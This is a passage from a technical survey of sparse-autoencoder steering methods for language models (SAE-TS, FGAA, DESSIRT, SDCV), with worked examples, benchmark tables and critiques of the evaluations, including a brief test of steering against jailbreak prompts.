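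The measurement works for any steering vector, including a mean-difference vector, so it can also be used to check for side effects. Chalnev and colleagues used it in an early experiment on the first-generation Gemma to find features related to weddings. Searching by similarity of decoder directions found features for parents and siblings, while searching by similarity of effects found features for venues, ceremonies and newly-weds. They picked the related features by hand, so the experiment is only an illustration that similar directions can have different effects.

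### The effect approximator

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear map, the effect approximator, to predict the effects of others, because finding a good vector for each feature by trial and error would take far too long. As test vectors, they used decoder directions from a larger dictionary of about 65,000 features for the same layer.

They set each vector's strength so that the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.5. If the loss is measured in nats, the usual unit, the model then assigns the correct next token about 40 percent less probability on (geometric) average. They did not use the same strength for every vector because the strength required differs between directions.

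The approximator takes a steering vector $v$, rescaled to length one, and predicts the measured effects:

$$\hat{y} = vM + b .$$

The matrix $M$ has a row for each dimension of the residual stream and a column for each feature. Column $M_j$ describes how the activity of feature $j$ in the text depends on the steering vector. The bias $b$ captures changes that occur whatever the vector is. Every vector in the data raised the loss by the same amount, so $b$ probably reflects what this amount of disruption does to text in general. The formula fails for a vector of zeros, because it predicts these changes even though such a vector can't cause any. The largest entries of $b$ are mostly for features that are active on a large share of tokens, including several that respond to the marker at the start of a text.

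Collecting the data is expensive. If each of the 50,000 vectors needed 896 continuations, the model had to write about 1.4 billion tokens, and a different layer requires a new set. After that, a vector for any feature in the dictionary takes a single calculation:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert} .$$

Chalnev and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ throughout and rescale $s$ to length one. The first term is meant to increase the target feature $j$, whose predicted change is $v \cdot M_j + b_j$. For a vector $v$ of length one, this change is largest when $v$ points along $M_j$. The second term counteracts the general effects of steering. Since $(vM) \cdot b = v \cdot (Mb)$, moving against $Mb$ pushes the features in the opposite direction to the bias $b$.

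### A worked example

Suppose a model's residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features. Let the columns of $M$ be $M_1 = (2, 1)$, $M_2 = (0.5, 0)$ and $M_3 = (0, 1)$, and let $b = (0.1, 0, 0.4)$. Feature 1 is the target.

The length of $M_1$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the first term is about $(0.89, 0.45)$. For the second term,

$$Mb = 0.1\,(2,1) + 0\,(0.5,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) = (0.2,\ 0.5),$$

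which becomes about $(0.37, 0.93)$ at length one. Subtracting gives $(0.52, -0.48)$, and rescaling gives $s \approx (0.74, -0.68)$. The table compares this vector with the one that omits the second term.

| Steering vector | Feature 1 (target) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $M_1$ only, before the bias | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SAE-TS, before the bias | 0.79 | 0.37 | −0.68 |
| Along $M_1$ only, with the bias | 2.34 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
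| SAE-TS, with the bias | 0.89 | 0.37 | −0.28 |

Subtracting the bias direction removes almost two thirds of the effect on the target, measured before the bias is added. It also brings the total change in feature 3 closer to zero, from 0.85 to −0.28, but hardly alters the effect on feature 2. The side effects grow relative to the target effect, with the changes in features 2 and 3 adding up to 72 percent of the change in feature 1, compared with 55 percent without the subtraction. The target effect shrinks this much because $M_1$ and $Mb$ point in similar directions. If they were at right angles, the vector would keep about 71 percent of the target effect.

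So although Chalnev and colleagues aim to minimise side effects, their formula contains no such minimisation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) does set up the problem that way. With all vectors scaled to length one, it looks for a new activation $h'$ that has a prescribed similarity $\alpha$ to the target direction $d$ and changes as little as possible along other meaningful directions $f$:

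$$\min_{h'} \; \mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\left(f^{\top}(h' - h)\right)^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d^{\top}h' = \alpha,\ \ \lVert h' \rVert = 1 .$$

This objective includes side effects explicitly, but it measures them as changes in the activation at the point of steering. These can differ from changes in the text, as the month feature shows.

### Why exact inversion does worse

It seems natural to use the effect approximator to look for a vector that raises feature $j$ and leaves every other feature unchanged. The pseudoinverse of $M$ gives the vector whose predicted effects come closest to this goal in the least-squares sense. In the small example, this vector is about $(0.99, 0.12)$ at length one, with effects of 2.11, 0.50 and 0.12 before the bias. It keeps nearly the full effect on the target and has little effect on feature 3, so it looks like the best choice.

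On Gemma, vectors from the pseudoinverse did much worse than those from SAE-TS, averaging 0.120 on the nine-topic test compared with 0.360. The gap varied widely by topic. In the first version of the paper, the pseudoinverse scored 0.163 on the topic of wanting to die, not far below the 0.199 for SAE-TS, but only 0.049 on weddings, where SAE-TS scored 0.550.

Errors in $M$ are a likely reason. The pseudoinverse gives the vector

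$$v \propto (MM^{\top})^{-1} M_j .$$

The inverse magnifies directions in which $M$ predicts little effect on any feature, because moving along them seems to adjust the target without disturbing the other features. But where the true effects are small, the fitted values are mostly noise. This problem can't arise in the example, where $M$ is exact. In the real case, $M$ has millions of entries estimated from samples of text, and the vector has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers to produce 16,384 desired feature effects.

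Chalnev and colleagues explain that following $M_j$ works, even though it ignores the other features, because the choice of strength in the training data already penalises side effects. Suppose two directions promote weddings equally at equal strength, but the first also disturbs many unrelated features. The first might raise the loss by 0.5 at a strength of 40, while the second does so only at a strength of 80. The training data then record about twice the effect on weddings for the second direction, although both vectors have length one. $M_j$ therefore favours directions that affect the target strongly for a given amount of damage to the model's predictions. This penalty covers only side effects that raise the loss, so it may miss a fluent drift into another topic.

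### The nine-topic test

Chalnev and colleagues tested SAE-TS on the base versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, steering at layer 12. The topics were anger, Christianity, conspiracy theories, French, London, love, praise, wanting to die, and weddings. At each strength on the smaller model, they sampled 256 continuations of 32 tokens after the words "I think". As in AxBench, gpt-4o-mini was the judge model, rating each text from 1 to 10, once for the target behaviour and once for coherence. They averaged the ratings, scaled both averages to between 0 and 1, and multiplied them to get the behaviour-coherence score:

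$$\text{score} = B \times C .$$

For each method and topic, they reported the score at the best strength. They also tested the decoder direction of the feature that SAE-TS targeted.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the published approximators in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. Their method, FGAA, reuses these approximators.

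| Method | 2B | 9B | 2B, Soo and colleagues | 9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.140 | 0.227 |

On the smaller model, SAE-TS scored almost three times as high as the decoder direction of the same feature and 66 percent higher than the mean-difference vector. The difference was largest for London, where the first version of the paper reports 0.575 for SAE-TS and less than 0.01 for each of the others. At its best strength, the SAE-TS vector produced sentences about the National Portrait Gallery and family homes in north London. The sample texts from the decoder direction were confused and never mentioned the city.

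On the larger model, SAE-TS's lead over mean-difference vectors shrinks to 34 percent, and the mean-difference vector scores higher on four of the nine topics. In the topic scores from Soo and colleagues, the remaining lead comes from London, praise and weddings, where SAE-TS is far ahead. Over the other six topics, the mean-difference vector averages 0.315 and SAE-TS 0.278. This may be because a single feature captures weddings well, while anger or conspiracy thinking is spread over several features that a mean difference can include together.

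The comparison depends heavily on the quality of the baseline. The figures in the first two columns come from the revised paper of 21 November 2024. In a version from earlier that month, the mean-difference vector averaged only 0.123 on the smaller model, while the other two methods scored about the same as in the revision. SAE-TS also led on eight of the nine topics on the larger model in that earlier version. The re-run supports the revised figures, but it isn't fully independent because it used the same approximators and a very similar test.

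### How much the test can support

All of these results come from base models continuing a two-word opening. The models had no instruction to follow, so the score doesn't measure whether steering makes them ignore a question, a failure that AxBench penalises. The test also has no prompting baseline, and a 32-token text has little room to drift or repeat itself. Chalnev and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller model with the opening "Surprisingly," and found a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt.

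They chose the best strength on the same texts they used for the final score. Wang and colleagues, following AxBench, instead kept separate instructions for the final score, and they let the model write up to 128 tokens. Choosing the strength on the test texts inflates every method's score to some extent. With 256 texts per strength, luck probably adds little, but the scores still apply only to a user who already knows the right strength for each topic.

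At those strengths, the model may have lost much of its general ability. Soo and colleagues measured the smaller model's perplexity on web text and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For all methods, perplexity began to climb at a strength of about 40. MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal below 50, then fell steeply between 50 and 150. The best strength for SAE-TS on London was 100, and the best strengths reported for FGAA's vectors include 80 and 120. These vectors all have length one, so their strengths are comparable. A steered model with a high behaviour-coherence score on a short text may therefore do poorly at other tasks.

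The coherence rating also can't detect when all the texts are alike, because the judge is given one text at a time. Above a strength of 160, the London vector produced almost nothing but texts about fashion shows and art exhibitions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a similar problem with automatic checks for loops and abnormal length. Some steered outputs passed these checks without a single failure, although their variety of words had fallen to a third of the normal level.

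The bias term may also have inflated SAE-TS's coherence scores. Coherence should fall as steering gets stronger, but with SAE-TS it first rose, from 0.64 without steering to about 0.71. Chalnev and colleagues traced this rise to the subtraction of $Mb$. Steering with that term alone raised coherence to 0.72 at a strength of 60, while random vectors brought no improvement. Steering might suppress features that mark incoherent text. But the term also added names to the texts, and at a strength of 100 almost every text contained a proper noun, so the judge may have taken names as a sign of good writing.

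An increase from 0.64 to 0.72 is one eighth, too little to explain a 66 percent lead on the smaller model if the bonus is no larger at other strengths. It would explain more of the lead on the larger model. The names might also help directly with a topic like London, and one sample text produced by the bias term alone mentions a video shot there. Chalnev and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 in all their experiments and did not subtract the bias direction from the baseline vectors, so the test cannot separate the contribution of $M_j$ from that of the bias term. Running SAE-TS with $\lambda = 0$, and the baselines with the same subtraction, would separate the two.

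### The limits of a linear map

The effect approximator assumes that a vector's effects follow from its direction in a linear way. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* sets out the usual justification. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the later activation of feature $j$ as a function of the residual stream $h$, a small push along a direction $d_f$ changes it by roughly

$$\Delta \phi_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(h)^{\top} d_f .$$

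The gradient depends on $h$, so adding the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, and the approximation gets worse as $\alpha$ grows. The approximator replaces these gradients with one average, measured at steering strengths high enough to disrupt the model noticeably.

Both problems occur in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's token scores. Like Chalnev and colleagues, they used layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2, but they used different dictionaries. Few features had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Features involved in recalling facts often had effects confined to several directions, while features involved in copying or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects. For a copying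 or rule-applying feature, the average effect over many texts may not describe its effect well in any of them.

Steering strength can change the kind of effect as well as its size. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature that is typically active on statements such as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained the disclaimer. At half the maximum strength, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, though only a minority of those texts were fully coherent. At the maximum strength, the disclaimer was also gone. A map fitted at one strength per vector cannot predict such a switch. SAE-TS can work despite these errors because it needs only a direction that promotes the target in most texts, and the user then searches for a suitable strength.

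### Targets outside the dictionary

SAE-TS can aim only at features in the dictionary that the approximator measures, and some of those may be too rare to show up in the training texts. To reach others, Chalnev and colleagues devised rotation steering. It learns one general relationship between the directions in which features write and the directions that make them appear in text:

1. Multiply $M$ by the decoder matrix to get $C = MW_{\text{dec}}$, which records how the two sets of directions correspond across all features.
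2. Factor this matrix by singular value decomposition, $C = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and discard the stretching factors in $\Sigma$. This leaves $R = UV^{\top}$, which turns a vector without changing its length.
3. Take the decoder direction of any feature from any dictionary trained on the same layer, multiply it by $R$, and subtract the bias direction as in SAE-TS.

A rare concept may have a feature only in a very large dictionary. Rotation steering can use that feature without new measurements, because $R$ applies to every direction at the layer.

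On the smaller model, rotation steering averaged 0.312, below SAE-TS but well above the mean-difference vector. In the topic scores from the first version, it beat SAE-TS on five of the nine topics, including French and conspiracy theories, but scored far lower on Christianity and London. Rotation steering thus improves on plain decoder directions by about four fifths as much as SAE-TS does, without needing a separate column for each feature. Much of the mismatch between detecting and producing a concept may therefore be systematic, and one correction may fix it for many features. However, both methods include the bias term, which could account for some of the shared improvement.

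Neither method helps if no dictionary for the layer has a suitable feature. For example, no feature in the larger model's 16,384-feature dictionary responded to London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues targeted a mixture of three features: one for large cities including London, one for cities in general and one for the United Kingdom. They had to find these features by hand, and the approximator does not determine which features make up a concept or how much weight each should get.

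## Can contrasting examples pick the features and set their weights?

Labelled examples can replace the manual search for a target such as London. The usual method is to encode texts with and without a behaviour, subtract one average sparse code from the other, and keep the features that differ most, each weighted by its difference. In January 2025, Soo and colleagues introduced Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA), which passes the result to the effect approximator from SAE-TS. On the nine-topic test, FGAA scores 29 percent higher than SAE-TS on the smaller Gemma 2 and 15 percent higher on the larger one, but Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features on the same topics. Later work suggests that the features with the largest differences are not the best to combine, and offers two ways to choose a better set.

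### From a difference of codes to a steering vector

Decoding all the feature differences would just return the mean-difference vector without its reconstruction-error term. To produce a different vector, a method has to drop some of the features or turn them into a vector in another way, and FGAA does both.

It needs few examples. For conspiracy theories, Soo and colleagues used ten short texts about secret cabals, hidden aliens and the like, and ten others that mixed debunkings with remarks about the weather and phone batteries. The method then works as follows:

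1. Encode every token, average the sparse codes over each set of texts, and subtract: $\Delta = \bar{z}^{+} - \bar{z}^{-}$.
2. Set $\Delta_f$ to zero for every feature that is active on more than 1 percent of tokens in general text. Such features tend to dominate the difference even when they have little to do with the topic.
3. Do the same for features that respond most strongly to the marker at the beginning of a text. Soo and colleagues found a whole family of these, which often introduced artefacts into the steered text.
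4. Keep the $n_1$ largest positive entries and the $n_2$ most negative ones. Call the resulting list $t$.
5. Use the matrix $M$ and bias $b$ of the effect approximator to compute

$$s = \frac{Mt}{\lVert Mt \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert} .$$

If $t$ contains only feature $j$, then $Mt$ points along the column $M_j$, and the formula reduces to SAE-TS with $\lambda = 1$. If $t$ contains several features, $Mt$ is a weighted sum of their columns. FGAA therefore applies SAE-TS to a combination of features, in proportions set by the examples.

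Soo and colleagues rescale $t$ so that its entries sum to one, and report that this steers better than rescaling it to length one, though they are unsure why. The printed formula divides by $\lVert Mt \rVert$, which cancels any rescaling of $t$, so the two choices should give the same result. Either their code departs from the formula or the improvement was noise.

Negative entries were harmful. For praise, the features with positive differences mostly concern encouragement, good wishes and admiration, while the negative ones range from crime and fatigue to sarcasm and possessive pronouns. Suppressing such a varied set can remove things the model needs for ordinary writing. The negative features also changed a lot with the choice of undesired examples. Soo and colleagues therefore set $n_2$ to zero in the main test.

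Some of the positive features are also unexpected. For praise, the feature with the largest difference (3.13) is for sentence openings and transitional phrases, ahead of one for positive feedback (2.06). On the larger model, the top five features for conspiracy theories include one for the word "the". The filters remove features that are common everywhere, but not those that the ten positive examples happen to share. A person reading the list could delete these features, but FGAA has no step for this.

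### FGAA on the nine topics

Soo and colleagues used the behaviour-coherence score and the base Gemma 2 models from the SAE-TS experiments, with 100 continuations per vector and strength.

| Topic | SAE-TS, 2B | FGAA, 2B | Mean difference, 9B | SAE-TS, 9B | FGAA, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.264 | 0.322 | 0.241 | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| Christianity | 0.355 | 0.482 | 0.380 | 0.306 | 0.364 |
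| Conspiracy theories | 0.336 | 0.373 | 0.420 | 0.320 | 0.413 |
| French | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.324 | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| London | 0.557 | 0.519 | 0.052 | 0.341 | 0.343 |
| Love | 0.432 | 0.580 | 0.380 | 0.288 | 0.544 |
| Praise | 0.268 | 0.591 | 0.252 | 0.538 | 0.579 |
| Wanting to die | 0.220 | 0.364 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| Weddings | 0.551 | 0.610 | 0.265 | 0.571 | 0.560 |
| **Average** | **0.365** | **0.470** | **0.273** | **0.347** | **0.398** |

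On the smaller model, FGAA scores highest on every topic except London. On the larger model, it scores highest on only four of the nine: French, London, love and praise. Its lead on London is 0.002, and love alone accounts for more than half of its total lead over SAE-TS. The plain mean-difference vector still scores highest on anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories, although FGAA narrows the gap on the last two. This fits the idea that such topics are spread over several features.

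The comparison's main weakness is how Soo and colleagues chose the feature counts. For each topic and model, they tried every $n_1$ from 1 to 8 on the test itself, with 30 continuations per value, and kept the best. SAE-TS used one hand-picked feature, without a similar search. Because the search included $n_1 = 1$, FGAA could use a single feature whenever a blend did worse. Soo and colleagues acknowledge that the best count seems to depend on the topic, so someone with a new topic would have to repeat the search. Fixing the count on some topics and testing on others would show how much of FGAA's lead remains.

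For anger on the larger model, the search chose only the feature that SAE-TS already targeted. The two vectors are identical, yet they score 0.236 and 0.212, so differences of this size on a single topic mean little. Averaging over nine topics should shrink this sampling noise to roughly 0.01, well below the average lead of 0.051. Chance in the final sampling therefore doesn't explain the result, though tuning might explain part of it.

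FGAA's vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those from SAE-TS on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger one. Both methods subtract the same bias direction, which raises the similarity between any two of their vectors. Even if the two target terms were at right angles to each other and to the bias direction, the finished vectors would have a similarity of 0.5. The high averages are therefore weaker evidence than Soo and colleagues suggest that the methods independently arrive at similar solutions. FGAA's similarity with mean-difference vectors is only 0.23 and 0.26, although it starts from the same kind of difference. Filtering and the approximator together greatly change the direction, but the experiment doesn't separate their contributions. Separating them would require decoding the filtered list directly and testing the result as a steering vector.

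FGAA damaged general ability at about the same strengths as the other methods, and the same was true on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. However, Soo and colleagues compared the methods at equal strength rather than at equal effect on the behaviour. If FGAA needs less strength to produce the same effect, it could still do less damage in use.

### Steering without the effect approximator

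Because a new effect approximator is expensive, other methods simply add the selected features' decoder directions.

In *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) call their version Sparse Activation Steering. They use contrasting prompt pairs to isolate features that reinforce or suppress a behaviour, and test the resulting vectors on Gemma 2 models. In their February 2025 abstract, they claimed finer-grained control. In the abstract of the version accepted at the conference COLM, they describe the steering as "on par with its dense counterpart" and say its advantage is interpretability, for instance because features are easier to combine. Larger dictionaries also gave vectors with fewer active features. On this evidence, moving the mean difference into the dictionary's space makes the vector easier to interpret but no more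 effective.

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, got cleaner contrasts by using 500 groups of sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so topic can't explain the difference in codes. For each language, they subtracted the average code of the other languages from that language's average code and kept the three features with the largest differences in either direction. They decoded these features into a vector and added it once, at the last token of the prompt, in the final layer of Gemma-3-12B-it. They chose the steering strengths using separate validation questions.

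Average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.8 percent on XCOPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect; from 45.6 to 49.8 percent on XNLI, an inference test; and from 54.8 to 62.6 percent on PAWS-X, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Choosing three coordinates of the raw activation in the same way gave only 45.8 percent on XNLI and 55.2 percent on PAWS-X. Dictionary features evidently work better than raw coordinates when so few are chosen. A complete mean-difference vector would have been a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

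It is also unclear what the steering improved. Each question in XCOPA and PAWS-X has two possible answers, and the unsteered model did barely better than guessing. Wang and Koehn presented the questions without the model's chat format, and some of the gain may come from correcting a preference for one answer letter. A control that mapped activations towards English instead of the target language did even better on both tests, reaching 67.5 percent on PAWS-X. If moving towards either language helps, the features probably do something less specific than strengthening the target language.

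### Why the top-scoring features are not the best set

All these methods rank features by a statistic and cut the list at some point. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether that finds the best features to steer with. They compared four statistics:

- the difference in a feature's mean activation between positive and negative texts;
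- the difference in how often it is active;
- a combination that requires both differences to be large;
- the mutual information between its activation and the behaviour, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

Liu, Wang and Zou steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B at layer 14 on three tasks: following the information in a prompt when it conflicted with what the models had memorised, writing more positively, and avoiding toxic language. They varied the number of features from 100 to 1,500. Success generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell, so features further down the list added little or worked against the ones at the top.

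Next, they fixed the number of features at 100, kept the 50 highest-ranked, and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the random selections beat the original top 100. This is weak evidence that those selections were better, because repeated runs of the same method varied by one to three percentage points in many cases, and the best of 32 draws will often look good by luck alone. The experiment does suggest that the exact order matters little in the middle of the ranking.

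Liu, Wang and Zou explain the missed features by feature splitting: a dictionary often divides one concept among several similar features. One of them may be very active on the examples and rank high, while its relatives rank low even though their decoder directions would have a similar effect. Their remedy, neighbour-integrated feature selection, brings the relatives back in:

1. Take the top $2k$ features as a pool, where $k$ is the number wanted in the end.
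2. Go down the ranking. Add each feature together with the few features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to its own, and stop when the set has $k$ members.
3. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity to one of the ranked features.

Success rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and statistic, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while a measure of fluency hardly changed. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, it rose in 11 of 12 cases, by about one point. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, was for toxicity in the Llama model with features chosen by mean activation. This result needs some caution because using more features in this case made the model produce meaningless text, which a toxicity classifier counts as a success. Liu, Wang and Zou used only 100 features here to avoid the problem.

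A control on the smaller Gemma model supports the neighbour method more strongly than the random draws do. Averaged over the four statistics, plain ranking kept the output non-toxic 68.6 percent of the time and the neighbour method 69.9 percent. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool lowered the figure to 66.4 percent, and taking ten times as many features gave 66.5 percent. So similarity to a high-ranked feature helps in choosing features, though the gain is small.

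But the method strengthens whatever features the statistic has found, relevant or not, so it can't correct a poor initial selection. The second-ranked feature for toxicity responds to discussions of differing values in relationships, and its nearest neighbours concern women's health at work and programming errors. The fourth is more relevant. It responds to strong anger, and its neighbours are about profanity and hostile reactions.

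The study also tested ordinary mean-difference vectors. Features chosen by any of the four statistics beat them on five of the six combinations of model and task, even without neighbours. The exception was conflicting information on Gemma-2-2B, where the mean-difference vector reached 60.3 percent and the best dictionary method reached 60.1 percent with neighbours. The biggest lead was for positive writing on Llama, where features chosen by mutual information reached 65.6 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the mean-difference vector, and fluency was only slightly lower, at 4.26 compared with 4.37. Features chosen by mean activation reached 59.7 percent on the same task, but fluency fell to 3.98, so part of their lead may reflect stronger steering.

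### Matching how often features are active

Adding similar features makes sense if each contributes something the others lack. If they are redundant, adding them only increases the weight on one direction. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) chooses features and their weights together instead of ranking features separately. The method, DESSIRT, describes each set of texts by its features' firing probabilities, the share of activations on which each feature is active. It then looks for the vector that should bring the model's firing probabilities closest to those of a target set.

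The measure of closeness is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ in the target set and $q_i$ in the starting set, its contribution is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_i)+H(q_i)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) .$$

This equals the information that checking whether the feature is active gives about which set an activation came from. It is zero when the feature is equally likely to be active in both sets. A rise from 1 to 11 percent contributes about 0.037 bits, while a rise from 45 to 55 percent contributes about 0.007. So a change in a rarely active feature counts for more than an equally large change in one that is active about half the time.

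To predict what a steering vector will do, Morise treats the firing probability as a smooth function of the encoder's input,

$$q_i(v) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\,[a_i + (vW_{\text{enc}})_i]\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's response before steering, $\sigma$ is here the S-shaped logistic function, and $\beta$ sets its steepness. If $w$ lists the weights of the chosen features, the steering vector is $v = wW_{\text{dec}}$. Expanding the total divergence to second order gives

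$$J(w) \approx J(0) + g^{\top}w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{\top}Qw .$$

The slopes $g$ and curvatures $Q$ can be calculated from the dictionary's weights and the two sets of firing probabilities, without generating any steered text. This takes much less computation than the effect approximator. However, the formula predicts changes in the activations at the point of steering, not in the text that follows.

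The algorithm builds the set one feature at a time. At each step, it calculates the best weight for each remaining feature, given the features already chosen, and how much adding that feature would reduce the divergence. It adds the feature with the largest reduction and then recalculates all the weights.

Suppose two features are near-duplicates, each with slope −1 and curvature 1, with an interaction of 0.9 between them. Either one alone lowers the divergence by 0.5. Once the first is in the set, adding the second lowers it by only another 0.03. An unrelated feature with slope −0.5 and the same curvature lowers it by 0.125, so it is the better second choice, though ranking the features individually would put it third.

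When the curvature is close to zero or negative, the approximation gives an enormous weight. To prevent this, Morise calculates a similar quadratic penalty for moving away from a reference set, typically general text, and excludes any feature whose penalty exceeds a fixed budget. The budget applies to each addition separately and doesn't cap the total penalty of the finished vector. Raising the budget did not always strengthen the steering, and lowering it did not always protect fluency.

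### Seven types of question

Morise tested the method by having the model write one question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. The prompt doesn't specify the type of question, which the steering vector is supposed to determine. The seven types are questions about criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence and alternatives. DeepSeek 3.2 wrote the examples, and Qwen3.6-27B removed those that did not fit their type, leaving between 10,000 and 16,000 for each. The budget's reference set pooled all seven types, so the budget kept the output close to questions in general.

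The main baseline is Morise's reimplementation of SDCV, which amplifies the features that best separate positive from negative examples. SDCV comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. The table shows the share of 200 test topics on which the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote the intended type. Each entry is the best result among settings with an average fluency and form rating of at least 4.9 out of 5.

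| Question type | DESSIRT, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 20 | DESSIRT, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 0.950 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.640 | 0.755 | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.955 | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 0.995 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
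| Evidence | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.965 | 0.795 | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |

At layer 20, the two steering methods score almost the same, averaging 0.865 and 0.858. At layer 31, DESSIRT averages 0.946 and the other method 0.884, and three quarters of that gap comes from scope questions. DESSIRT also had an extra setting to tune, because Morise tried two budgets for it and reported the better result on the test topics.

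The differences are larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which Morise trained a dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 16. With a minimum rating of 4.5, DESSIRT scored 0.850 on evidence and 0.895 on alternatives, compared with 0.490 and 0.570 for SDCV. It scored lower than SDCV only on scope, 0.495 to 0.725.

DESSIRT beats prompting on five of the seven types on both models, an unusual result for steering. But the comparison slightly favored DESSIRT, because the model that judged the output had also filtered the examples. The vectors therefore came from thousands of questions that this model had accepted as matching their type, whereas a prompt can only describe the type. Scope seems to be especially hard to describe. Even when DeepSeek was given explicit instructions, the filter accepted only 64 percent of its scope questions, compared with at least 89 percent for every other type. Prompting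 did much better for causes on the Llama model, with 0.855 against 0.440.

Morise also ran a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It added a baseline called SAE-CAA, which keeps the largest and smallest entries in the difference of codes and decodes them directly. This is close to FGAA without the approximator. Morise used ten features per method and simplified DESSIRT to consider only the slopes. On a harmlessness rating from 0 to 5, the unsteered Llama model averaged 4.47 over 100 jailbreak prompts, the simplified DESSIRT 4.86, and the other steering methods between 4.65 and 4.79. The test included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure whether the vectors also made the model refuse those.

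Only four of the ten features DESSIRT chose there were obviously linked to safety or refusal. The other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Many highly ranked features were about equally common in harmful and harmless answers, so ranking features by the difference between the two would have missed them.

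## Can a dictionary remove noise from a mean-difference vector?

FGAA and DESSIRT build a new vector from selected features. A more cautious approach keeps the mean-difference vector and uses the dictionary only to correct it. In their developers' own tests, the two best-known methods of this kind steer better than the plain vector, but removing noise explains only part of the gain. Sparse Autoencoder-Denoised Concept Vectors (SDCV) amplifies the features that best separate the examples and removes none. SAE-RSV subtracts features that a language model labels irrelevant, but two thirds of its improvement comes from features it adds.

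### Why encoding the finished vector misleads

The obvious way to look for noise is to pass the mean-difference vector through the encoder and see which features activate. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi tried this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They computed a corrigibility vector from 290 pairs of multiple-choice answers at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and encoded it with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features. For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no behaviour.

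| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

The two lists are nearly the same. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, also had features 4888 and 15603 at the top. These features therefore reflect the encoder rather than what the corrigibility vector does.

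The cause is the encoder's bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$. A mean-difference vector is much shorter than any ordinary activation, so the bias dominates the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because training sets the bias to offset components that ordinary activations share whatever the text is, and subtracting one activation from another cancels these components.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the shared components contribute −90 to a feature's response and the bias contributes +90. If a text adds another 5, the response is 5. The difference vector contains the 5 but not the −90, so the encoder adds the bias to 5 and returns 95. Making the vector ten times as long gives 140, which is further from the correct value.

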